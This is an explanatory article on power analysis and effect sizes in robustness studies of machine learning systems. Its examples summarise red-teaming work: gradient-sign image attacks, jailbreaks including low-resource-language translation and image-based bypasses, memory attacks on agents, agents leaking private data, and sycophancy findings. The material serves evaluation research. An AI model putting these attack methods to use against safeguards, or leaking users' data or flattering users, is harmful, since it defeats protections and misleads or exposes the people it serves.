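# Post-hoc power analysis and effect sizes in machine learning robustness evaluation

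## What robustness studies measure and the statistics they use

Robustness evaluation measures how often a machine learning system fails on inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail, whereas an ordinary accuracy test samples the kind of inputs the system will normally receive. Researchers report the result as a rate, compare that rate between two systems (or between one system with and without some protection), and use statistics to test whether the difference could be due to chance. The samples are often small because a single attack on a chatbot can require text from two models, the one under attack and another that grades its answers. Many researchers defend a small sample by citing the size of the difference and a power calculation, which estimates the chance that a study like theirs would detect a real difference. A power calculation made after the data are collected is called post-hoc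 power analysis, and researchers disagree about its value.

### Attacks, defences and threat models

An adversarial attack is a procedure for producing an input that makes a system give a wrong or forbidden output. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how to build such inputs in one step. Training a classifier already requires a cost function J, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The attack works out, for every pixel of an image x, which direction of change would raise J, and then moves each pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction:

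x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Each pixel changes only slightly, but the changes all push the classifier's output in the same direction, so they add up over thousands of pixels. Shifting the pixels of a photograph by the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change one classifier's answer. With a larger ε, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images of handwritten digits.

A defence is any change to a system, its training or its surroundings that is meant to make attacks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both clean and attacked digits, a method now called adversarial training, and the network's error rate on attacked digits was 17.9%.

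Neither percentage can be interpreted without ε, because an attacker allowed to change the whole image can always succeed. A robustness claim therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. The attacker's goal might be any wrong answer or a particular one, such as getting a malware scanner to pass a malicious file. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Capability covers what the attacker can change. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "evasion" for attacks that alter the inputs of a trained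 classifier and "poisoning" for attacks that interfere with its training.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the usual threat model allows the attacker to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests every entry against the same four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust entry has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack.

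Attackers of chatbots usually want forbidden content rather than a wrong label, so they use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a defence meant to stop a language model from giving out information about chemical weapons. It adds two more models, one to screen inputs and one to screen outputs. With the screening models, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without them.

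### The attack success rate and its judge

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked prompts, that meet a stated criterion for success. Studies differ in which of the two they count and in the criterion they use, and the rate depends on both.

One choice is whether to count failures that would have happened without the attack. The CIFAR-10 model above gets 24.7% of images wrong under attack, but it gets 6.4% wrong with no attack. Counting only the images it first classified correctly, the attack succeeds on about 18.3 out of every 93.6, or 19.6%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input has to be classified correctly. Language models also fail without an attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight language models harmful prompts in plain form and got unsafe responses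 11.08% of the time. When they turned the same prompts into jailbreaks, the rate was 18.65%. Only the difference, 7.57 percentage points, might be due to the attack.

Another choice is how many tries the attacker gets. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version of the rate like this, for n harmful requests ("goals") and up to K responses to each:

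attack success rate = (number of goals with at least one successful response among K) / n

This metric is the share of goals achieved in at least one of K tries, not the share of responses that succeed, so it rises with K even if the attack doesn't improve. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, 90 tries produce at least one success about 60% of the time (1 − 0.99⁹⁰).

A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each attack succeeded. This is trivial for an image classifier, because a program only has to compare two labels. Text is harder to judge, and studies do it in different ways. A keyword judge marks an attack as successful whenever the response contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. Sharma and colleagues instead graded answers against a rubric of technical points that a harmful answer would contain. The choice of judge can change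 the measured success rate drastically. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and found a success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore treat a measured success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, given a distribution of goals, a success criterion and a set of conditions. A bad judge or poorly chosen prompts can make the estimate consistently too high or too low, and more data will not correct this. Sampling error comes from testing a limited number of prompts, and it is the only kind of error that p-values, confidence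 intervals and power address.

### P-values and confidence intervals

Suppose a team tests a jailbreak on a chatbot with and without a filter, using 50 harmful prompts for the unfiltered version and 50 different ones for the filtered version. The jailbreak succeeds on 15 prompts (30%) without the filter and on 5 (10%) with it.

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. In that case, the best estimate of the common rate would be 20%, and the difference between two samples of 50 would have a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 × 2/50) = 0.08. The observed difference of 0.20 is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives p ≈ 0.012. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

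A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference in 95% of repeated studies. Here it runs from about 5 to 35 percentage points, so the filter very probably helps against this jailbreak, but the team has only a vague idea of how much.

(In practice most teams would send the same 50 prompts to both versions. Paired data of that sort need a different test. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe the standard one, McNemar's, which uses only the items on which the two systems disagree. Two separate sets of prompts keep the arithmetic simple.)

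### Effect sizes and Cohen's labels

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data used to find it. Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) point out in *NLPStatTest* that two systems almost never perform exactly alike. A large enough test set will therefore make even a tiny difference significant. An effect size measures how large the difference is, regardless of sample size. The simplest is the gap in percentage points, which is 20 in the example. Researchers often prefer a standardised effect size, which they can compare across studies and use in a power formula.

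For scores on a scale, the usual effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the observations. If two models average 65 and 60 on some measure of harmfulness, and scores within each model have a standard deviation of 10, then d = 0.5. The toolkit that Zhu and colleagues built instead divides by the standard deviation of the paired differences, which is much smaller when the two models tend to score high and low on the same items. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation is about 4.5, and the same five-point difference gives d ≈ 1.1.

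For rates, the counterpart is Cohen's h:

h = 2·arcsin√p₁ − 2·arcsin√p₂

Observed rates are noisier in the middle of the scale than near its ends, so the arcsine stretches the ends to make equal values of h about equally easy to detect. For 30% against 10%, h = 1.159 − 0.644 ≈ 0.52. The same 20-point difference gives only 0.40 between 60% and 40%, but 0.93 between 20% and zero. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, used h to measure how far harmless rewordings of a question shift a model's accuracy. They chose it partly because it treats rises and falls alike and comes with thresholds.

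Those thresholds come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, whose 1988 textbook *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* set 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, for d and h alike. Shlomo Sawilowsky extended the scale in 2009, with "very large" from 1.2 and "huge" from 2.0. They are rules of thumb from behavioural research, and nobody derived them from attacks on machine learning systems. Applying the formula to the rates above gives a rough idea of where robustness results fall:

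| Comparison | Rates | h | Cohen–Sawilowsky label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe responses without and with jailbreaks (Maple and colleagues) | 11.1% and 18.7% | 0.21 | small |
| Worked example, without and with the filter | 30% and 10% | 0.52 | medium |
| Errors of the most robust CIFAR-10 model, without and with attack (Bunzel) | 6.4% and 24.7% | 0.53 | medium |
| Errors on attacked digits, without and with adversarial training (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 89.4% and 17.9% | 1.60 | very large |
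| Jailbreaks not refused, without and with classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) | 86% and under 5% | over 1.92 | very large or huge |

A filter that cuts attack success by two thirds counts as "medium" on this scale. The label reflects how easily a study could detect the change, not how much harm the change prevents.

### Power

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result if a true effect of a stated size exists. Missing such an effect is a Type II error. Reporting a difference where none exists is a Type I error, and a significance threshold of 0.05 holds that risk at 5%. Many researchers treat 80% power as the minimum a study should have.

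The formula for two arms follows from the arcsine. After the transformation, a rate observed on n prompts has a standard error of about 1/√n whatever the true rate is, so the difference between two arms of n prompts each has a standard error of √(2/n). A true effect of size h therefore sits |h|·√(n/2) standard errors away from zero. To reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided test, the observed difference has to land at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true one in a bell curve, and so

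power = Φ(|h|·√(n/2) − 1.96)

where n is the number of prompts per arm and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. (The formula leaves out the tiny chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, and it becomes unreliable when an arm can expect only a handful of successes.)

For true rates of 30% and 10% with 50 prompts per arm, |h|·√(n/2) is 0.516 × 5 = 2.58. Subtracting 1.96 leaves 0.62, and Φ(0.62) is about 0.73. Doubling the sample to 100 per arm raises power to 95%. Turning the formula round gives the sample size for 80% power:

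n = 2·((1.96 + 0.84)/h)² ≈ 59 per arm

The required sample size grows with the inverse square of Cohen's h, so it rises quickly as the difference shrinks. Distinguishing a 20% rate from a 10% rate takes about 195 prompts per arm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a figure of about 4,670 per arm for detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

The statement "This study has 73% power" is incomplete because power depends on the effect to be detected. The study has 73% power to detect a fall from 30% to 10%, but its power differs for other effects.

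### Four calculations that get confused

The same formula serves four purposes, and most of the confusion comes from losing track of where the effect size came from.

*Power planned in advance* is based on a difference that the team expects, or would be sorry to miss. The team chooses this difference before collecting any data and solves for the sample size, n. Detecting a fall from 30% to 10%, for example, takes about 59 prompts per arm. For designs too complicated for a formula, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The team generates many artificial datasets in which the assumed effect is real, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the result is significant in the right direction. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) used this method, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each candidate sample size and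 an effect taken from a pilot study. Exclusions then removed 24% of the data, more than expected, leaving 501 attack sequences. This was still between the sample sizes of 456 and 608, for which one version of the simulation had estimated power of 93% and 97%.

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a given sample size and power, usually 80%. With 50 prompts per arm, it is h = 2.80/5 = 0.56, which from a base rate of 10% means a rate of about 32%, a gap of 22 points. The gap has to be wider near the middle of the scale. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), with 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task, puts it at about 28 points near a 50% success rate, and makes no claims about differences of 10 points or less for individual combinations. The calculation does not use the observed gap,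 so it gives the same result before and after the experiment. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, nevertheless reports minimum detectable effects in a table headed "Post-hoc power analysis".

*Post-hoc power at an effect stated on outside grounds* is calculated after the data are collected, but uses an effect size from another source. This might be an earlier study of a similar filter, or a company policy that a defence must at least halve the success rate to be worth having. If the success rate must fall from 20% to 10%, 50 prompts per arm give a power of about 29%, so a filter that just met the standard would go undetected about seven times in ten.

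*Observed power* is also calculated after the data are collected, and it assumes that the true effect equals the observed one. Our team observed rates of 30% and 10%, which give a power of 73%. If the attack had succeeded on 12 of the unfiltered prompts instead of 15, the same calculation would have given 48%, with the design unchanged. Card and colleagues advise against computing power from the observed outcome of a single experiment, though the value of the practice is disputed.

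The term "retrospective power analysis", another name for post-hoc power analysis, is ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues use it both for simulations that start from an effect size suggested by previous studies, which is the third calculation, and for resampling from the data just collected, which is close to the fourth.

### Significance, importance and external validity

A statistically significant result may not be practically important or hold in other settings. In the filter example, p ≈ 0.012 means only that luck is a poor explanation for the gap between 30% and 10%. Practical importance depends on how much harm a successful attack does and on how attackers behave. If each attacker can try ten times, and the tries are independent, the filter lowers the chance of at least one success from 97% to 65%. A developer worried about weapons instructions might find that nearly worthless, while one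 worried about rude language might be very pleased. External validity is the degree to which a result holds in other settings, where a setting is the combination of model, task, attack, judge and conditions. The team tested one chatbot, one jailbreak and one judge. Another hundred prompts of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around the 20-point gap, but they would not show whether the filter works on next year's model or against an attacker who knows about it.

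## The case for post-hoc power when effects are large

Some attacks and defences change a success rate by tens of percentage points, a difference that is clear after a few dozen trials. The case for post-hoc power is that when even a cautious estimate of such an effect implies high power, critics cannot dismiss the result just because the sample was small. This argument holds for some published results, but several studies skip the cautious estimate and report power only at the observed effect.

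### How few trials a large effect needs

The adversarial training experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues had a Cohen's h of 1.60. By the two-arm formula, about seven images per arm would give 80% power to detect a true difference that large. (Formulas based on the bell curve are crude with so few observations, but 20 images per arm would be enough by any method.)

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on the long-term memory of AI agents, used this reasoning before collecting data. It ran each condition 40 times because the authors expected some defences to move the attack success rate from near 100% to near 0%. For each model, the observed effects were either at most 2.5 percentage points or at least 97.5. A fall from 39 successes in 40 runs to none in 40 has a p-value below 10⁻²⁰ under Fisher's exact test, which does not rely on a normal approximation. The paper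 also reports that the design has a power of only 0.21 to distinguish a 0% success rate from a 10% one.

Ackerman and colleagues go further. They compared a model's answer to one original question with its answers to a handful of rewordings, and suggest that Cohen's h may suit such small samples better than a p-value because it does not depend on sample size. But for the same reason, h can be large by chance when there are few trials. One success in two trials against none in two gives h = 1.57, which is "very large" on Sawilowsky's scale, yet four trials are too few to show a real difference. A large effect size supports a small study only if it is reported with some measure of how much it could vary by chance.

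### Schimmack's argument from asymmetry

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack combines the two in a 2026 post on the blog Replication Index, *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations*. He uses z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. Suppose a study finds z = 6. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference, in standard errors, starts at 6 − 1.96 = 4.04. If the true difference were only that large, the power would be Φ(4.04 − 1.96) = Φ(2.08), or about 98%. So the study very probably had high power, even if luck inflated its result.

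The same steps give a much less useful answer when the result is weaker:

| Observed z | Power at the observed effect | Power at the lower 95% limit | Power at the upper 95% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.96 | 50% | 5% | 97.5% |
| 2.80 | 80% | 13% | over 99% |
| 4 | 98% | 53% | over 99% |
| 5 | over 99% | 86% | over 99% |
| 6 | over 99% | 98% | over 99% |

Power cannot exceed 100%, so as z grows, the whole confidence interval for power is pushed toward that limit. Schimmack therefore argues that one study can show that its power was high, but can rarely show that it was low or middling. Schimmack illustrates this difficulty with a psychology experiment that had groups of 52 and 74 people. The observed d was 0.43, which gives a power of 65%, but the confidence interval for d was compatible with any power from 6% to 99%.

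The row for z = 4 matters most in practice. A study with that result could truthfully report 98% observed power, yet its data are also compatible with a power of 53%, the cautious figure at the lower limit. That cautious figure reaches 80% only when the observed z is about 4.76.

In the filter example (30% against 10%), z was 2.58 and observed power was 73%. The interval for power runs from about 9% to over 99%, so the 73% estimate is almost uninformative. With 50 prompts per arm, reaching z = 6 would require rates of about 63% and 10%, while with 200 per arm, 34% and 10% would be enough.

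Critics, including Card and colleagues, reply that observed power only restates the p-value. Schimmack accepts that it cannot explain a single non-significant result, because a weak result always produces a low figure. But in an earlier post, Replication Index's *Post-Hoc Power Is Not Just Another p-Value*, Schimmack answers that the p-value concerns false alarms, while power concerns missed effects. For a result with z = 6, the power calculation does use only z, but it predicts that an exact repeat of the study would almost certainly reach significance again, which most readers would not work out for themselves.

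Schimmack also objects to accepting planned power while distrusting post-hoc power. The true power of a design does not depend on when someone calculates it. Researchers often plan a study around an effect estimated from earlier data, and that estimate has sampling error too. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, for instance, took its planning values from a pilot of 386 attack sequences. Schimmack argues that an estimate too noisy to judge the study that produced it is also too noisy to plan the next one. This is right about plans built on estimates, but it doesn't apply when a team plans around the smallest effect it considers worth detecting, because the team chooses that number and it has no sampling error.

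Low power is easier to detect across many studies than in one. If five studies each have a 30% chance of a significant result, the chance that all five are significant is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Schimmack uses such calculations to test whether a published literature contains more significant results than its studies could plausibly have produced, which would suggest that nonsignificant results went unpublished.

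Predicting that a repeat will succeed assumes that it uses the same design and population. When a result with z = 6 fails to replicate, the most likely explanation is often a real change between the two studies, such as a new version of the model in the case of a jailbreak.

### Observed effects and detectable effects

Some robustness papers report the minimum detectable effect and then check whether the observed effect exceeds it. This check is observed power in another form. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is 2.80 standard errors, so an observed effect exceeds it exactly when observed power exceeds 80%.

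Clearing that threshold narrowly means little, because the table above shows that the true power could be 13% at z = 2.80. For the lower limit to imply 80% power, the observed effect has to be about 1.7 times the minimum detectable effect (4.76 / 2.80).

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) reports some effects well above its minimum detectable effect and one close to it. The study used images to bypass models' refusals and compared conditions on the same 313 prompts. On Gemma-3-4B, both of the main steps in one experiment were about twice the minimum detectable effect, or z ≈ 5.6, and the lower confidence limit implies a power of about 95%. On GLM, one of the steps only just reached the minimum detectable effect, and the authors call that result "power-limited". They also warn that a null result does not rule out effects below this threshold.

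*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) studies gender bias in student writing, not robustness, but it has the kind of small sample that the argument is meant to defend, with about 20 essays per gender in each condition. With a biased language model as the writing assistant, the observed d was 1.51 against a stated minimum of 0.985. The study's own formula gives a minimum of 0.87 for the sample sizes it lists, so the margin is larger than the authors thought. By the same approximation, z is about 4.9, and power at the lower limit is about 83%. The control condition also reached significance (p = 0.045), but its d of 0.66 was below the minimum of 0.91, and the authors rightly advise caution about that result.

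Pooling data can turn weak results into a strong one. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models become more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they want to hear, when they work as agents. Across six models, with 1,200 responses per arm, the reported difference was 12.8 percentage points (z = 5.72). Even the lower 95% confidence limit for z implies about 96% power, so the reported power of "over 0.99" is at most slightly too high. The published numbers are slightly inconsistent, because a standard test of a 12.8-point difference with 1,200 responses per arm would give a z of at least 6.3, but correcting this would strengthen the result. For single models, with 200 responses per arm, the reported power ranges from 0.42 to 0.80. Power of 0.42 corresponds to z ≈ 1.76, which is not significant, and even 0.80 is compatible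 with very low true power. The pooled result therefore supports a claim about the six models together, but not a ranking of them.

### Why 200 questions were enough for GuidedBench

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten jailbreak methods on 200 harmful questions and then examined whether 200 was enough. It resampled its results 1,000 times at sample sizes from 10 to 200 and measured the width of the 95% confidence interval for each method's success rate. The width fell steeply up to about 100 questions and slowly after that, averaging 6.21 percentage points at 200. Because the gaps between methods typically exceed 10 points, the paper estimates that pairwise comparisons have more than 90% power.

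That interval is surprisingly narrow. For a yes/no score with a success rate near 50%, the width at n = 200 would be

2 × 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.139

or about 14 points. Two features of the benchmark explain most of the difference.

The first is partial credit. For each question, the authors listed the items that a useful harmful answer would have to contain, 4.3 on average, and the score is the share of those items in the response. A response with two of four items scores 0.5. For a given mean, scores between 0 and 1 vary most when every score is either 0 or 1, so partial credit reduces the spread. Success rates are also low. The best method scored only about 30%, and at that rate even a yes/no score would have a narrower interval of 12.7 points. At 5%, the interval would be 6 points.

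A width of 6.21 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.22 per question. Two methods with that spread and a true gap of 10 points would differ by about 4.5 standard errors, giving power above 99%. With yes/no scoring, the same 200 questions would give only 64% power to distinguish 30% from 20%, and 52% to distinguish 50% from 40%. Huang and colleagues are right that their sample can separate typical methods, but a team that used 200 questions with a yes/no judge would have less power.

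At least one of the ten methods had a success rate near zero, where intervals are very narrow, so comparisons between the strongest methods probably have less power than the average spread suggests. With the average spread, the smallest gap the benchmark would detect 80% of the time is about 6 points, so the ranking of methods closer than that remains uncertain.

### Fifteen agents and a recalculation

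The argument from asymmetry fully supports one comparison in a 2026 privacy evaluation but not two others. The researchers tested fifteen computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a person's email, calendar and other applications. Each of the 117 scenarios gave the agent an ordinary request and placed private information nearby. For example, one asked for a status update to a manager when the to-do list also contained medical appointments. The researchers had used a search procedure to find scenarios that made agents leak private information, so this was a robustness test even though no attacker took part.

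When refusals are excluded, the leak rate ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents in this main experiment read application state as text. In a smaller deployment experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked through a real interface on 50 of the scenarios. Most runs hit a 20-step limit before they finished. Among the usable runs that remained, Opus leaked in 6 of 14 and Sonnet in 8 of 10.

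The researchers reported retrospective power for four comparisons. Cohen's h ranged from 0.51 to 2.09, and the power was 0.997 or higher every time. For the two deployment comparisons, those figures match the formula

power = Φ(|h|·√n − 1.96)

with n = 50. This is a one-sample formula, which suits a comparison between one observed rate and another rate already known exactly. Here both rates are estimates, and the table's own label refers to a two-proportion test. For arms of different sizes, the two-sample formula is

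power = Φ(|h|·√(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) − 1.96)

The value of 50 is also too high, because the leak rates come from the 14 and 10 usable runs. The recalculated column below applies the two-sample formula to the study's published rates and counts, and does not appear in the study itself.

| Comparison | Leak rates | h | Published power | Runs per arm | Recalculated power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
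| Best and worst agent | 14% and 98% | 2.09 | 1.000 | 117 and 117 | over 0.999 |
| Without and with the best defence | 65% and 40% | 0.51 | 1.000 | 117 and 117 | 0.97 |
| Opus, main and deployment experiments | 14% and 43% | 0.66 | 0.997 | 117 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Sonnet, main and deployment experiments | 46% and 80% | 0.72 | 0.999 | 117 and 10 | 0.59 |

The Sonnet comparison also uses two different denominators. The 46% leak rate covers all 117 scenarios, including those the agent refused, while the 80% covers only usable runs. Excluding refusals from both arms gives rates of 54.5% and 80%, which lowers h to 0.55 and power to 0.38. The difference is then no longer significant (p ≈ 0.10).

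Because the agents faced the same scenarios in both experiments, pairing their outcomes would reduce noise. If the paired outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the two-sample calculation would give exactly h·√n, which would justify the one-sample formula. But only 14 of the Opus runs could form pairs, and with n = 14 the power would be 0.70.

Even these corrected figures use the observed effect. For Opus, z is about 2.3, so the 95% interval for the effect corresponds to power anywhere from 7% to 99%. A reader who saw only the published 0.997 would think the deployment result was nearly certain to repeat, but the data are also consistent with a small true shift. The researchers were more careful in the text than in the table, warning that the denominators of 14 and 10 were small and advising against reading the shift as a precise estimate.

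The minimum detectable effects need the same correction. The study reports h = 0.26 for 117 scenarios at 80% power, or a rise of 11.7 points from a leak rate of 65%. For two independent samples, the minimum is h = 0.37, or about 16 points.

None of this affects the comparison between the best and worst agents. With 117 scenarios each, z is about 16, and the lower limit is about 14. The scenarios came from only 28 templates, but power would still be above 99.9% if each template counted as a single observation. With ten scenarios per agent, Fisher's exact test would detect a true difference between rates of 14% and 98% about 99% of the time. The researchers picked this pair after seeing all fifteen results, which tends to exaggerate a gap, but an 84-point gap would still be large even if much of it were exaggeration. The defence result is also fairly safe. The 25-point drop in that row is smaller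 than the drop in the main finding, where leaks fell from 51.7% to 15.8% of runs that the agents did not refuse.

### Results where the effects are smaller

The argument applies only to large effects, and recent evaluations of language models often find modest ones. In the jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues, the rate of unsafe responses to plain prompts ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. With jailbreaks, the rates for every category lay between 14.78% and 22.66%. No category can therefore have risen by more than about 21 points, and the rate for sexual content fell to 17.67%.

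The rates can be even lower against the strongest models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges called the response harmful. A single persuasive prompt with no follow-up succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5, 3.00% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The attack succeeded eighteen times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, but the difference is only seven percentage points. Distinguishing 3.00% from 0.42% with 80% power takes roughly 400 independent attempts per model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examined eight test suites, and none had 80% power to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate.

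A large effect can also be hard to detect when each observation takes a lot of computation. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, trained vision models on computer-generated scenes chosen to be difficult, then searched for the scene on which each model did worst. Their method reduced this worst-case error by an average factor of 2.11 relative to standard training. The search used up to 150 million queries, but the sample size for comparing methods is the number of random seeds used to train each model. They compared methods with a two-sided Mann-Whitney U test, which uses only the rank order of the results. With three seeds per method, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10 (2 of the 20 possible orderings), so even a hundredfold reduction in error would not be significant at the 0.05 level. With four seeds, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

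Researchers can measure power after the fact without relying on the observed effect by planting effects of known size in their data. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) did this with twelve runs of each undefended agent. The authors randomly split the runs into two groups of six and made a random set of attacks fail in every run of one group, as a defence would. They counted how often statistical tests detected the difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, a randomisation test on all twelve runs detected a planted effect of three percentage points every time and an effect of two points 74.5% of the time. McNemar's test on a single run per group detected the three-point effect 29.5% of the time and the two-point effect 12.8% of the time. The authors caution that the rates are only illustrative because all the synthetic data came from one pool of twelve runs. The planted effects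 were the same for both tests, so the difference in power came entirely from the number of runs and the choice of test.

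## The case against power computed from the observed effect

The standard critique of observed power, *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001), predates the measure's use in robustness papers by two decades. Hoenig and Heisey argue that observed power can't show whether a non-significant result means that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. Researchers had hoped that it could, and Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended calculating power after a non-significant result. Two of the journals required or requested the calculation.

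### Observed power as a restatement of the p-value

Their derivation uses a one-sided test of whether a mean is above zero. Write z_p for the observed mean divided by its standard error. The p-value is the chance of a value at least that large if the true mean is zero:

p = 1 − Φ(z_p)

The test is significant when z_p exceeds a cutoff z_α, which is 1.645 for a threshold of α = 0.05. Observed power assumes that the true mean equals the observed one. Repeats of the study would then scatter around z_p instead of around zero, and each repeat would be significant if it landed above z_α. The chance of that is

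observed power = 1 − Φ(z_α − z_p)

The cutoff is the same for every study and the p-value determines z_p, so anyone who knows the p-value can calculate the observed power without seeing the effect size, the sample size or the data. For a mean of 1.4 with a standard error of 1, p is 0.08 and observed power is 1 − Φ(0.245), or 40%. When p equals α, z_p equals z_α and observed power is 1 − Φ(0), or 50%, because if the true effect were at the cutoff, half of all repeats would land above it.

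Two-sided tests add only the small chance of a significant result in the wrong direction:

| Two-sided p-value | z | Observed power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 1.64 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 73% |
| 0.001 | 3.29 | 91% |
| 0.000001 | 4.89 | 99.8% |

The 73% power in the filter example is therefore just its p-value of about 0.01 on another scale. "Power above 0.99" means that p is below about 0.00002. That is strong evidence against chance, but reporting the power alongside the p-value adds no further evidence.

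Converting observed power to a p-value does help catch mistakes. The privacy evaluation of fifteen agents gave a power of 0.997 for the change in Claude Opus 4.7's leak rate, which would require a p-value of about three in a million, but the recalculated z of about 2.3 gives p ≈ 0.02.

A simulation makes the same point as the algebra. In University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* (2021), Clay Ford drew two samples of ten from populations whose means differed by a tenth of a standard deviation. The p-value was 0.72 and the observed power 5.3%. Ford repeated this 2,000 times and plotted one number against the other, and high p-values always came with low power. Another example compared two groups of 40 with true success rates of 50% and 70%. By the two-arm formula, that design has a power of about 45%, but the simulated data gave p = 0.26 and an observed power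 of 27%. (The normal formula gives 20% for p = 0.26. The p-value included a continuity correction, and the power calculation did not.)

Hoenig and Heisey caution that observed power at p = α is 50% when the test statistic is normally distributed, but can be arbitrarily high when its distribution is skewed. Success rates near zero have skewed distributions, so the table is only a rough guide for them.

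Others object that observed power gives false reassurance. *Misplaced Confidence in Observed Power* (2019) criticises a clinical trial that reported 89.7% power to detect a difference in rates of major cardiac events, a figure calculated from the trial's own estimate of that difference. Under a normal approximation, an observed power of 89.7% is compatible with a true power as low as 24%. In security research, *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) concludes that post-hoc power statements are "best disregarded", partly because small studies can exaggerate their effects. The paper instead calculates power at fixed effect sizes chosen to represent typical effects in the field.

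### Why higher power does not support a null result

Suppose two teams each test whether a defence makes a chatbot less accurate on ordinary questions, and neither finds a significant loss. Team A gets z = 1.8 (p = 0.07) and Team B gets z = 0.3 (p = 0.76). Their observed powers are 44% and 6%.

Someone who uses power to interpret null results would trust Team A's more, since Team A apparently had a better chance of finding a loss and still found none. But Team A's estimated loss is almost significant, while Team B's is close to zero. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox". Observed power rises with z, so the non-significant results with the highest observed power always have the most evidence against the null hypothesis.

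Observed power also cannot support the argument "we had high power and found nothing, so there is probably nothing there", because in a test based on the normal distribution, a non-significant result never has observed power much above 50%.

### Detectable effects as upper bounds

Hoenig and Heisey also reject a more careful alternative, in which a researcher calculates the minimum detectable effect and concludes after a null result that the true effect is probably smaller than that.

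They construct a study with a mean of 2 and a standard error of 1.0255. A two-sided test needs a mean above 1.96 × 1.0255 = 2.01, so the result just misses significance. If the true mean were 4, the test would have had a power of

1 − Φ((2.01 − 4)/1.0255) ≈ 97.4%

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data do not exclude a true mean of 4. Yet detectable-effect reasoning implies that a mean of 4 is very unlikely, because the study would almost certainly have detected it.

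This is an extreme case, because the result is as close to significance as it could be. The problem arises much more often with the usual 80% convention. At 80% power the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors, and the upper end of the 95% interval is z + 1.96 standard errors, so the interval includes the minimum detectable effect whenever z is above 0.84. This covers any non-significant result with p below about 0.40 and an estimate in the expected direction. In Hoenig and Heisey's example the minimum detectable effect is 2.87, far below the interval's upper end of 4.01.

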